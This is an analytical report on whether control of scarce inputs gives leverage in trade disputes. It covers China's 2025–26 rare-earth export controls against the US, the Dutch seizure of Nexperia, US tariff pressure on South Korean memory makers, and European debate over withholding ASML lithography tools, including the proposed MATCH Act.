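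Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026, but the meeting brought American buyers little further relief. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* noted that the White House no longer said China would effectively eliminate its controls, only that China would address shortages. In June, China blacklisted MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the two companies that had received the most American funding to replace Chinese suppliers, according to FDD's *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026). MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported that China's magnet exports to the United States in August were 13% lower than a year earlier.

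On 9 November, China extended its suspension of the October controls, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A separate suspension of restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States lasts until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

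A week after China's announcement, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. The new rule requires overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify their users, and adds licensing requirements for chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). China called the rule economic coercion and promised a response (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). The threat of renewed shortages had not stopped Washington from acting on a matter it considered important.

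China's slow deliveries may also weaken its next threat, since Washington may expect supplies to stay tight even if it yields. A former Chinese foreign ministry official, quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), called the slow pace deliberate and said China would now fulfil its promises step by step. Delivering slowly preserves China's leverage during a negotiation, but it encourages the United States to pay for substitutes.

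The Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare-earth supply, by CSIS's count. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials and guaranteed it $110 a kilogram for two of the main magnet metals for ten years. But American production covered only about a third of the country's consumption of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, and China supplied most of the rest. New projects should meet much of the American military's demand by the end of the decade, but CSIS doubts they will supply enough heavy rare earths for commercial buyers.

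### Other reasons for the American concessions

Washington had other reasons to settle. Its tariffs raised costs for American importers, and share prices fell sharply after Trump threatened the 100% tariff in October. China had also stopped buying American soybeans, which hurt farmers, many of them Trump's supporters. Nvidia wanted the H20 restriction lifted, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the reversal. Some of the other restrictions were easy to drop because officials had imposed them partly to bargain with.

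The case for rare earths as the main cause is strongest for the London agreement. Washington had restricted software, ethane and jet engines in response to China's limits on rare earths, and it promised to lift those restrictions only if China sped up approvals. The case is weakest for the H20 decision, which Nvidia's lobbying and Bessent's argument about Huawei could explain on their own. In the November deal, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule looks like a direct exchange for the suspension of China's new controls, but the deal also covered soybeans and tariffs.

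Some of the American tariffs would have ended even without China's rare-earth controls. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs, and Trump lifted the affected tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026). Rare earths gave China influence over the timing and content of American concessions, but a supplier without China's other means of pressure should not expect the same results from withholding an equally scarce input.

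### The Nexperia affair

China used a similar method against the Netherlands in October 2025. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Washington had blacklisted its Chinese owner, Wingtech, in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule extended those restrictions to Nexperia (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

On 30 September, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of Nexperia's major decisions under the Goods Availability Act, which the government had last invoked in 1952. He accused the company's chief executive of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets abroad. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the order allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions but did not transfer ownership to the state. In a separate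 case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee.

China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites within two weeks of the Dutch order. Nexperia dated the ban to 4 October, four days after the order, according to GPS Daily, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) dates it to 14 October. The ban was effective because about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Karremans had authority over the headquarters under Dutch law, but he could not use it to get finished chips out of Dongguan.

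Carmakers across Europe feared shortages. The Dutch government negotiated with Beijing, but the first public promise to resume shipments came in Trump's deal with Xi. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2025), Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and called China's steps "a show of goodwill". Taylor Wessing suggests that pressure from the car industry may have influenced the decision.

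China did not recover everything, because the minister could not withdraw the court's measures. In November 2026, the court ordered Wingtech not to interfere with Nexperia, and court-appointed officials prepared to approach investors about a stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Li reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026) that Nexperia is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others for allegedly building a competing supply chain in China.

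### The three episodes and the four tests

| Test | Japan, 2010 | United States, 2025 | Netherlands, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quick substitute | Met, though stocks outlasted the crisis | Met; factories stopped within weeks and new supply needs years | Met; one plant handled most shipments |
| Loss falls harder on the buyer | Unclear, because the interruption was short | Met for rare earths, less clearly for the whole trade dispute | Met; the ban threatened car production across Europe |
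| Supplier can survive retaliation | Met | Met, though American software and engine restrictions hurt | Met; the Dutch sought talks |
| Legal and political power to act | Political power only; China published no order | Met | Met |

China passes the second test in the rare-earth dispute partly because the goods are cheap. It supplied about 12,900 tons of the rare-earth compounds and metals that the United States imported in 2025. That amount would be worth about $1.4 billion at the $110 a kilogram guaranteed to MP Materials, and most rare earths sell for less. China could forgo that income for years, but the shortages threatened American industries worth hundreds of times as much.

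### China's advantages over the middle powers

The largest difference between China and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea is size. China's size let it match American tariffs and risk a dispute over magnets spreading to farm goods and aircraft. Each of the other three would lose far more if a dispute spread. They also rely on American military protection, so Washington could threaten to withdraw it, a threat it could not make against China.

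Beijing also has closer control of its producers. State-owned groups dominate Chinese rare-earth mining and refining, and the government restricted the export of their technology and the movement of skilled workers to foreign projects. These groups cannot campaign publicly against a cut-off, as ASML or Samsung could, or easily supply customers from abroad, as JSR did through its Belgian venture in 2019. The Dutch government controls ASML's exports, but ASML depends on light sources from San Diego, as Nexperia depended on its plant in Dongguan.

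The middle powers share China's main advantage, control of a product that buyers cannot quickly replace. ASML's monopoly is stronger than China's position, since several countries already mine or refine some rare earths. The Dutch, Japanese and Korean governments also have licensing systems that let them slow deliveries gradually and restore them as part of a deal.

Photoresist and HBM, which factories use continuously, resemble rare earths more closely than lithography machines do. But the loss of magnets hurt American carmakers directly, whereas a photoresist shortage would first stop factories in Taiwan. To hurt American AI companies without cutting off everyone else's chips, Japan would have to make TSMC's photoresist licences conditional on whose chips TSMC made with it. China's October notice is a model for such conditions, but China suspended it before anyone could learn how well they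 worked.

Japan is also vulnerable to China's controls. Beijing restricted rare earths in 2026. CSIS says the aim was to deter Japanese support for Taiwan, while Beijing says it is opposing Japanese remilitarisation. Exports to Japan of yttrium oxide, which is needed for chipmaking equipment, fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国氧化钇1至9月对日出口降至18吨，较去年同期887吨骤减约98%* (2026). The Japanese government denies that supplies are about to run out, but one large maker of electronic components says it is relying on stockpiles. If Tokyo threatened to withhold photoresist from China, Beijing could stop the remaining shipments.

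## South Korea's memory chips and American tariff pressure in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, demand for memory chips far exceeded what Samsung and SK Hynix could produce. That year, the United States threatened the two companies with tariffs, urged them to build memory factories in the country and reportedly asked for a share of their profits. If supplying a scarce AI input gives a middle power influence over the AI leader, that influence should be visible in these negotiations. South Korea has avoided or delayed several American demands. But it has won no better tariff rate than countries that make no memory chips, and its government has responded to the threats with counter-arguments and talks and has not threatened to withhold chips.

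### The 2025 trade deal and its chip clause

In October 2025, South Korea pledged to invest $350 billion in the United States, which in return agreed to cut its tariffs on Korean goods from 25% to 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling* (2026). *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows* (Stan, 2026) reports that the deal also promised South Korea terms on chips "no less favourable" than those of competitors with a comparable chip trade, which probably means Taiwan. This clause stops Washington from singling out Korean chips, but a tariff on all imported chips would still apply to them.

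At a press conference in September 2026, President Lee Jae Myung described the deal as a compromise that his government had accepted because of the tariffs, its relations with Washington and the terms that Japan, Taiwan and other neighbours had already agreed. He had insisted that South Korea would fund only projects with "commercial reasonableness", and the two sides did not agree on that phrase until the morning of his second summit with President Donald Trump. These details come from 황 (2026), *李 대통령, 美 반도체 추가투자 요구에 "기업 의견 존중·국익 보호"*, which also reports that the governments were still arguing over how South Korea would recover its money and who would bear any losses. Officials had told Lee that an agreement was close, but he disliked parts of the text and reopened the talks.

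South Korea had a chance to back out of its investment pledge when the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. Washington replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on all countries, and a Korean trade official expected it to restore the old rates through Section 301, a law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices, according to Asiae's *U.S. Launches Section 301 Probe*. In July, Washington announced a Section 301 tariff of up to 12.5% on South Korea and other countries over forced labour. Seoul kept its pledge throughout, presumably because it expected the tariffs to return.

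### The memory shortage of 2026

AI data centers use large amounts of both HBM and ordinary memory, and HBM makers use much of the same equipment for other memory chips, so AI companies' growing purchases left less memory for other buyers. In June, American industry groups representing businesses from carmakers to medical device manufacturers warned that the shortage threatened their members and asked the Trump administration to help increase supply, according to Edaily's *美산업계 "메모리 공급 부족, 가격에 영향…美생산 늘려야"* (2026). A month later, chipmakers told the administration that intervening in the market could make the shortage worse, according to Edaily's *반도체업계, 美정부에 "메모리 공급난 개입 땐 상황 악화"* (2026).

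Edaily's *美민주당서 “삼전닉스 보조금 축소에 공급부족” 비판* (2026) reports that Democrats blamed the memory shortage on the administration's decision to reduce promised subsidies for Samsung and SK Hynix. That explanation is doubtful, because neither company's main American project makes memory wafers. Still, the criticism shows that a tariff on memory would hurt the administration politically, since voters were already paying more for electronics.

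South Korea's chip exports tripled from a year earlier to $44.82 billion in June, and direct exports to the United States rose almost fivefold to $6.49 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*. Most of the increase came from higher prices.

### Requests for factories and a share of the profits

Early in 2026, Trump warned that memory makers without American factories could face tariffs of up to 100%. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly urged Samsung and SK Hynix to build in the United States, speaking at the site of their American rival Micron's new plant. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK face new pressure to expand investment in US*, notes that both companies had just committed to huge projects at home and had little business reason to build memory factories abroad.

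The request for a share of the profits reportedly came in June. According to an industry source quoted in *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'*, Deputy US Trade Representative Rick Switzer told South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, that American companies had contributed to the chipmakers' profits by buying so many chips. South Koreans were already debating whether the two companies should share their profits with domestic suppliers, and Switzer reportedly argued that American partners deserved a share on the same grounds. A senior Korean official confirmed the claim without giving details. The trade ministry said it was unaware of the request, and Washington did not comment.

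If the account is accurate, it suggests that American officials resented the prices but had no cheaper supplier, and that they thought South Korea needed their goodwill enough to consider an unusual request.

In September, Washington revived its plan for a chip tariff. Edaily's *"美서 반도체 안 만들면 각오해"…러트닉, 표적관세 예고* (2026) describes a scheme that would reduce or waive the tariff for companies building chip factories in the United States. "If you don't build here, expect to pay," Lutnick said. A presidential official in Seoul then confirmed that chip investment was part of the talks between the two governments. According to Wang's *US chip investment push puts ownership at center* (2026), South Korea was then close to choosing the first project for a $200 billion investment fund created under the 2025 deal.

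American officials could also use Taiwan as a comparison. Stan cites a Korean analysis that Samsung and SK Hynix would have to invest about six and a half times more in the United States to match TSMC. On 4 December, after attending a groundbreaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, Trump renewed the tariff threat, saying that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300%, depending on the industry.

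### The November report and President Lee's reply

On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) ruled that 14 economies were burdening American commerce by keeping too much manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). In its report on South Korea, USTR criticised government support for cars, petrochemicals and especially chips. Its main example was a planned group of four factories in the country's south-west, for which Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won (about $300 billion). USTR argued that tax breaks and public spending on power and water would cause an oversupply of memory chips.

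The United States also objected to South Korea's target of $200 billion in annual chip exports by 2030 (정, 2026, *美, '과잉생산' 원인으로 韓 반도체·車 육성 정책 지목*). At June's rate, South Korea would export that much in less than five months.

The office proposed a tariff of up to 15% on Korean goods, a total that includes most existing duties. For goods already subject to the 12.5% forced-labour tariff, the rate would rise by at most 2.5 percentage points. Some goods would be exempt, and the proposal takes account of separate tariffs under Section 232, the national-security law that Washington has used for cars and steel. The rate could rise to 25% if talks fail or South Korea breaks its commitments. The office is accepting comments until 5 January 2027 and will open a hearing on 25 January, before the tariffs can take effect.

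President Lee rejected the charge of overproduction on 29 November. He said the world was short of chips, prices were soaring and South Korea would simply do its job, according to Edaily's *美 광주 팹 견제에 李 “할 일 하면 된다”…中경제협력은 "실력"(종합)* (2026). Yi (2026) reports in *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* that he also defended state support, arguing that companies could no longer compete without it.

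Lee was right about the market in 2026, but the American complaint was partly about factories that would not produce chips for years. Memory makers have often built too much during a boom and suffered when prices fell, as they did in 2019. Even so, trying to discourage new Korean factories during a shortage makes little sense if Washington wants cheaper memory. It makes more sense as a way to get those factories built in the United States, which is how Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, interprets it in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* (Lee, 2026).

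Japan, Taiwan, the European Union and Switzerland would also pay no more than 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). Switzerland is the best comparison for judging how much leverage memory gives South Korea, because it received the same limit without controlling a comparable chokepoint. The others supply other things that AI chipmaking needs. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said that keeping the rate at 15% would be "more than a good result", a modest aim for a country whose products are in such demand.

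The trade ministry disputed the report's findings, said it was not considering major changes to its industrial policy and promised to continue talks. Neither the ministry nor President Lee responded by threatening to restrict memory exports. In September, Lee had told investors in New York that South Korea would double its chip production capacity within five years and build AI supply chains that could withstand outside shocks, according to The Korea Times' *Lee pledges to double chip output in 5 yrs* (2026). Threatening to stop supplies would weaken South Korea's case for American investment, which relies on a promise of reliable supply.

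### Where the next memory factories will be

South Korea's potential leverage depends on memory being made where its export controls apply. If Samsung or SK Hynix made memory wafers in the United States, Seoul could not require export licences for their sale to American buyers, just as Japan could not require them for the resist that JSR's joint venture made in Belgium. The table shows that most of the planned memory production is still in South Korea. The dates for SK Hynix's plant at Yongin, south of Seoul, and the production goal for the south-western plants come from iFeng's *李在明：要千方百计加速推进大型芯片项目* (2026).

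| Project | What it will make | Timetable | Effect on Seoul's control of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packages, using wafers from South Korea | Construction began in August 2026; supply from late 2029 | Slightly weaker |
| Samsung, Texas | Chips designed by other companies, not memory | First plant due in 2026, second in 2030 | None |
| Micron, United States | Memory | $250 billion of investment by 2035 | Weaker, as Micron's output grows |
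| SK Hynix, Yongin | HBM and other DRAM | First plant due for completion in May 2027 | Stronger |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, south-western South Korea | Memory, from four plants | Aim to double DRAM capacity in five years | Stronger |

SK Hynix's $4 billion Indiana plant will only package and test memory, using wafers the company makes in South Korea. If Seoul stopped the wafer shipments, the plant would run out of material. But the stocks held there would give the United States some protection, and the plant would give it experience in one of the harder steps of making HBM.

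SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned a much larger American project, at about $45 billion, to build two factories in Marcy, New York, for NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. HBM is made from DRAM, so these factories would not have given the United States its own supply, but they would have been the first big step towards making Korean companies' memory wafers there.

According to *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* (Lee, 2026), Solidigm has abandoned the plan. SK Hynix had intended to pay for part of it by expanding a NAND factory in Dalian, China. The expansion required more American equipment, but Washington did not grant the export licences because officials feared the equipment would increase or improve chip production in China. The United States therefore lost a large investment of the kind its officials had spent the year demanding.

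The Trump administration wants the United States to make 40% of the world's chips by the time Trump leaves office in January 2029, but factories take too long to build for tariffs to move much memory production by then. President Lee said the Yongin site took six years to go from selection to groundbreaking, which was considered fairly quick. Slow development also threatens his own timetable, since the government hopes to build part of the south-western cluster on Gwangju Air Base, which the US Air Force also uses, once military operations move elsewhere.

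### The case that memory gives Seoul influence

American buyers would pay most of a tariff on scarce memory, because Samsung has little reason to discount a chip for them if it can sell it elsewhere at the market price. At June's rate, the United States would import about $78 billion of chips a year directly from South Korea. If it kept buying the same amount, a 15% duty would cost about $12 billion a year and a 25% duty more than $19 billion. A 300% duty would quadruple the price of each chip.

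These figures leave out much of the HBM in American data centers, because SK Hynix and Samsung send many stacks to Taiwan for packaging with processors. To tax that memory, Washington would have to charge duty on finished processors or servers, which would make American AI companies pay more for the equipment they need most. South Korean sellers would still bear some of the cost, because American companies buy so much AI memory that other customers could not replace all their orders.

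American behavior fits this argument reasonably well. Trump was still only threatening memory makers in December, many months after he first warned of a 100% tariff. The likely cost to American companies may have held him back. But his administration also had to rebuild its other tariffs after the Supreme Court ruling, and it may have considered a threat more useful than a tariff while companies were still deciding where to build.

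Samsung and SK Hynix have not agreed to make DRAM in the United States, and no Korean company has publicly agreed to share its profits. But Solidigm's plans were probably at least partly a response to American pressure, and they collapsed because of American export policy rather than Korean resistance.

Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose cooperation it needs. If those costs keep rising, Samsung and SK Hynix could invest less in the United States even if their government makes no threats. After reports of the Dalian dispute, China's state-run *Global Times* urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

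### The case that it does not

Washington kept equipment from SK Hynix's Dalian factory during the worst memory shortage in years, even though the company also supplies much of the HBM in American AI processors. It evidently did not expect SK Hynix or Seoul to respond by withholding HBM. Much like the American limits on ASML's sales to China, the measure was selective, restricting a NAND factory in China but not HBM production in South Korea.

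A complete ban on American tools for Korean factories would be much more destructive, because the factories also need American parts, software and maintenance. It would eventually reduce the supply of HBM to American companies too, so Washington would have good reason to try other measures first. Washington could approve fewer licences for Korean factories in China, or it could raise the general tariff to 25%. The higher tariff would also hurt Korean companies outside the memory industry. According to the US Trade Representative, manufacturing accounted for about 28% of South Korea's economy between 2021 and 2025, compared with 10% of America's.

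The United States also keeps troops in South Korea, under a defence treaty, to deter an attack from North Korea. A South Korean president could not assume that Washington would keep a dispute over AI memory separate from that commitment, and voters might not accept that risk to get a lower tariff.

The shortage therefore seems to have given South Korea some power to refuse or delay, but little to make demands. Refusing to build a factory in the United States has relatively small downsides and can look like an ordinary business decision. Asking for limits on American AI would be a much larger request, and South Korea would have to back it with an explicit threat.

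### The exports South Korea would put at risk

Chips made up just under 45% of South Korea's exports in June 2026, when monthly exports passed $100 billion for the first time. That month was not typical because memory prices were so high. Direct chip sales to the United States accounted for about 14% of chip exports and 6% of all exports, although chips sent to Taiwan and other countries for assembly also end up with American customers.

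Withholding only HBM would cost less than these totals suggest. The investment bank Bernstein estimates the two companies' combined HBM revenue at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month. That is roughly 5% of June's exports, and it is an upper estimate of the loss because some buyers are not American. The companies could also switch some production to ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce, though the switch would take time and might lower DRAM prices.

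On those figures, the lost HBM sales would be painful but bearable for a few months. The larger risk is American retaliation against other exports, including cars. The boom's high prices make American buyers more desperate for memory, but they also increase what Samsung and SK Hynix lose on every stack they hold back.

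## European threats to withhold ASML tools from the United States in 2026

In 2026, Europeans began to discuss using ASML's machines as leverage over the United States. Three American actions prompted the discussion: President Donald Trump's demand for Greenland, an order that cut off users of two AI models, and a bill in Congress that would force the Netherlands to tighten its controls on China. Commentators proposed taxing the machines or withholding them, but no Dutch minister is known to have threatened either. The Dutch government lobbied Washington, coordinated with Brussels and joined an American-led pact on chip supplies. It had political reasons for caution and also legal ones, since the EU's procedure against economic coercion is slow and Dutch export controls are not designed for retaliation.

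### Greenland and the idea of an export tax

In January, Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, to make Denmark sell Greenland. DenkWerk, a Dutch think tank, proposed limits on ASML's exports to the United States. *7 ways Europe could hurt the U.S. economically* (Edwards, 2026) collects suggestions from bank analysts, including a milder proposal from Macquarie to tax exports of goods that Americans would struggle to replace, such as chipmaking equipment.

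Europe could keep up an export tax for longer than a ban, because ASML would still be selling machines and the tax would raise money. But the tax would do much less damage. An EUV machine costs roughly $200 million, so a 25% tax would add about $50 million, while an advanced chip factory costs $20 billion or more. A tax on exports to the United States also wouldn't apply to most of the machines that make American AI processors, because those are in Taiwan. It would mainly raise the cost of the new American factories that Trump wants.

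Other items on the analysts' list involved much larger sums. Deutsche Bank noted that European countries owned $8 trillion of American bonds and shares. Analysts at Pantheon Macroeconomics cited American services exports to the EU, which were worth $295 billion in 2024. They thought that restricting these exports could do more harm than tariffs, though it would also hurt Europe more.

Joachim Klement of the investment bank Panmure Liberum expected Trump to escalate at first, then retreat within weeks if European governments held firm. He believed other disputes in 2025 had shown this pattern. The record was mixed, since China held firm and won concessions, but the EU dropped a plan for about $100 billion in duties on American goods and accepted a tariff deal.

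Trump withdrew the tariff threat on 21 January, after talks with Mark Rutte, the former Dutch prime minister who now leads NATO. European governments had not yet retaliated. Falling share prices and talk of retaliation may have influenced him, but withholding ASML tools was only one of many options Europeans had raised, and there is no sign that it was decisive.

The idea of using economic power more assertively outlasted the dispute. The next day, Gaastra (2026) argued in the Dutch economics journal *ESB* that other countries would increasingly exploit the Netherlands' dependence on them. Gaastra wanted Dutch policy to give more weight to economic power, including offensive measures, even if other aspects of prosperity suffered somewhat.

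### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, the American company Anthropic switched off two of its most advanced AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. Accounts differ on whom the order covered. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) describes an instruction to suspend access for users outside the United States. In questions put to the Dutch government, the shutdown was described as applying to people who were not American citizens. Aerdts (2026), a junior economics minister, replied in August that all users had lost access.

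Some of these accounts may describe the order, and others Anthropic's response to it. American export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company under such an order might therefore need to know its users' citizenship as well as their location. Anthropic may have shut out all users because it could not quickly check their citizenship.

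Casteels reports that Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks before Washington lifted the order's restrictions, which would mean they ended around the beginning of July. Aerdts confirmed in August that they had ended.

The Dutch government had received no warning. Aerdts acknowledged that Europe had no model as good as Fable or Mythos, but thought that losing one model would do little economic harm while other strong models remained available, including open ones that anyone can download. When asked how the Netherlands could develop more technologies that others depend on, as they do on ASML, Aerdts pointed to policies to make Dutch industry more competitive and did not mention withholding ASML's machines.

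That silence is limited evidence of what officials were considering. Aerdts said the government would not publicly discuss its analyses of strategic dependencies or its preparations for geopolitical incidents, though it could brief parliament in confidence.

The episode also showed that American restrictions could take effect much faster than European ones. An American order ended access to the models almost at once. If the Netherlands had responded by stopping deliveries of lithography machines, existing machines would have kept supplying the United States with chips, and the order would have ended long before any shortage appeared.

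### Boekestijn's proposed exchange

In December, the historian and former Dutch MP Arend Jan Boekestijn proposed a deal with the United States in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (Boekestijn, 2026). The United States would guarantee Europe access to its best AI models and chips, and in return it would keep its access to ASML's machines, including maintenance and upgrades. The two sides would also agree on restrictions on exports to China. If Washington refused Europe access to its models, it would get no more machines.

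Boekestijn presents the June order as still in force, although Washington had lifted it about five months earlier. Europe would therefore be asking for protection against a future order.

He raises several objections to his own plan:

- Refusing to supply an AI model does not in itself meet the EU's definition of economic coercion.
- Dutch export law gives no basis for commercial retaliation.
- Trump could retaliate against ASML, which depends on American technology.
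- A cut-off could harm Asian allies, including Taiwan.
- The United States could develop its own EUV machines, as China is trying to do.

Boekestijn concludes that the United States has more technological leverage than Europe, but that disrupting ASML would also disrupt the American chip supply. The last objection is the weakest in the short term, because even a well-funded American programme would probably take many years.

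The plan has an advantage he does not discuss. American AI companies want European customers, so Washington would give up much less by guaranteeing access than by limiting AI development, and a fairly weak threat might be enough. But the guarantee would be hard to enforce because a later administration could still suspend access on security grounds. The exchange would also do nothing to restrain the AI leader. It would secure American chipmakers' supply of machines and give American AI companies a more dependable European market.

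If Congress blocked a compromise, Boekestijn proposes that Europe negotiate secretly with China, offering some ASML machines in return for rare earths. He would exclude machines that could give the Chinese military the fastest chips. Even that limited offer would give Congress another reason to impose its own controls on ASML.

### Pax Silica, joined during the dispute

On 23 June, while the restrictions on Anthropic's models were apparently still in force, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed a declaration in Washington joining Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains and reduce reliance on China. Japan and South Korea were already members (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Netherlands had attended the launch but waited to sign until the European Commission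 did, also on 23 June.

Sjoerdsma had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act, the bill that would force allies to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government presented the Netherlands as a reliable partner, hoping to convince Congress that existing Dutch restrictions were enough. A threat to withhold machines from American buyers would have undermined that argument.

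The Dutch government did resist American influence elsewhere, blocking an American takeover of Solvinity in late May. Solvinity runs the Dutch public login system, and the government feared that American law could be used to reach data held in the Netherlands. Blocking the takeover was much less risky than restricting ASML's exports, because it did not threaten ASML's sales or its supply of American parts.

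### What the MATCH Act would require

Republican and Democratic lawmakers introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April. The bill would require the US government to seek matching controls from allies that produce essential chipmaking equipment. According to Sjoerdsma's (2026) written answers to the Dutch parliament, the draft texts would require allies to restrict exports to entire countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to refuse licence applications by default.

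Allies would have 150 days to comply. If an ally missed that deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules directly to that ally's equipment exports, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Trump signed the bill in late December and the 150 days began that day, the deadline would fall in late May 2027.

The Dutch government's main objections are that American law should not apply to exports from the Netherlands and that Dutch controls do not single out countries, because officials judge each application on its merits. The government has still refused every licence to export an EUV machine to China since 2019, so the practical difference would be smaller for EUV machines than for the older ones that ASML still sells there.

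The restrictions on servicing could have the fastest effects. The draft texts would let the United States require licences to maintain machines that Chinese customers already own, again with refusal as the default. Sjoerdsma noted that the impact would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions. Gore-Langton compares the possible disruption to the Nexperia affair, because Chinese factories make many ordinary chips for the rest of the world.

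The proposed MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut ASML's forecast 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster.

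### The bill in Congress

The MATCH Act had cleared a committee by June but looked unlikely to become law. Its prospects improved in November, when new evidence of Nvidia chips being smuggled to China strengthened supporters of tighter controls (Reiners, 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which is harder to block because it authorises military spending. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had already each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

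On 5 December, members of Congress were still trying to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, and 葉 reported that they expected a final vote on the bill before the year-end recess. The Act was not yet law, and its terms could still change.

Reiners expects that even if the bill passed, the White House would have discretion over how strictly to apply it. Trump has tried to protect Nvidia and keep good relations with Xi Jinping, so he might not enforce the harshest provisions. But ASML would remain exposed to a change of policy or a more hawkish president.

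A senior European official told reporters that the White House had described the MATCH Act as an initiative of Congress. The president can offer a concession on tariffs or export licences fairly quickly, as Trump did with China in 2025, but to stop the act, a Dutch threat would have to change legislators' minds or persuade the president to veto a defence bill. Some legislators might instead see a threat against American chip supplies as proof that the United States should have more control over ASML.

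### What Dutch ministers said about countermeasures

Dutch objections grew stronger as the US MATCH bill gained support. In November, the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners". During a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said that the government was focused on stopping the bill and that the Netherlands would always decide its own export controls, according to The News International's *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill* (2026).

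On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to". He said the restrictions went much too far and the government was preparing for the bill to pass (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The same day, almost every party present supported a motion urging Congress not to adopt the bill in its current form (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen*).

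Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December (Jucan, *Mutarea SUA care ar lovi cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa îngrijorează*, 2026). The next day, a parliamentary committee took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. The committee warned in its letter that the bill would replace partnership with coercion (Nieuws.nl, *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen*, 2026). On 4 December, Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

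None of these statements named a countermeasure. When an MP asked in June which laws could protect companies from the bill, Sjoerdsma said that European law offered several ways to limit the effects of foreign legislation, but refused to speculate about using any of them. "Preparing" could therefore mean legal protection for ASML, help for its suppliers, negotiations over exemptions or retaliation, though his answer fits protection better than retaliation.

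The most obvious form of protection is the EU's Blocking Statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to comply with foreign laws that the EU has listed and lets them claim damages for losses those laws cause. If the EU listed the MATCH Act, ASML would have to break either European or American law. When the EU listed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the United States. ASML would have at least as much reason to comply with American law, since it needs American parts as well as American customers.

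The government also had to consider Chinese retaliation. A Chinese decree allows Beijing to act against foreign organisations that help enforce other countries' extraterritorial laws. ASML could therefore face penalties from Beijing if it stopped servicing machines in China and from Washington if it did not. Reiners warns that Beijing might punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from following American policy.

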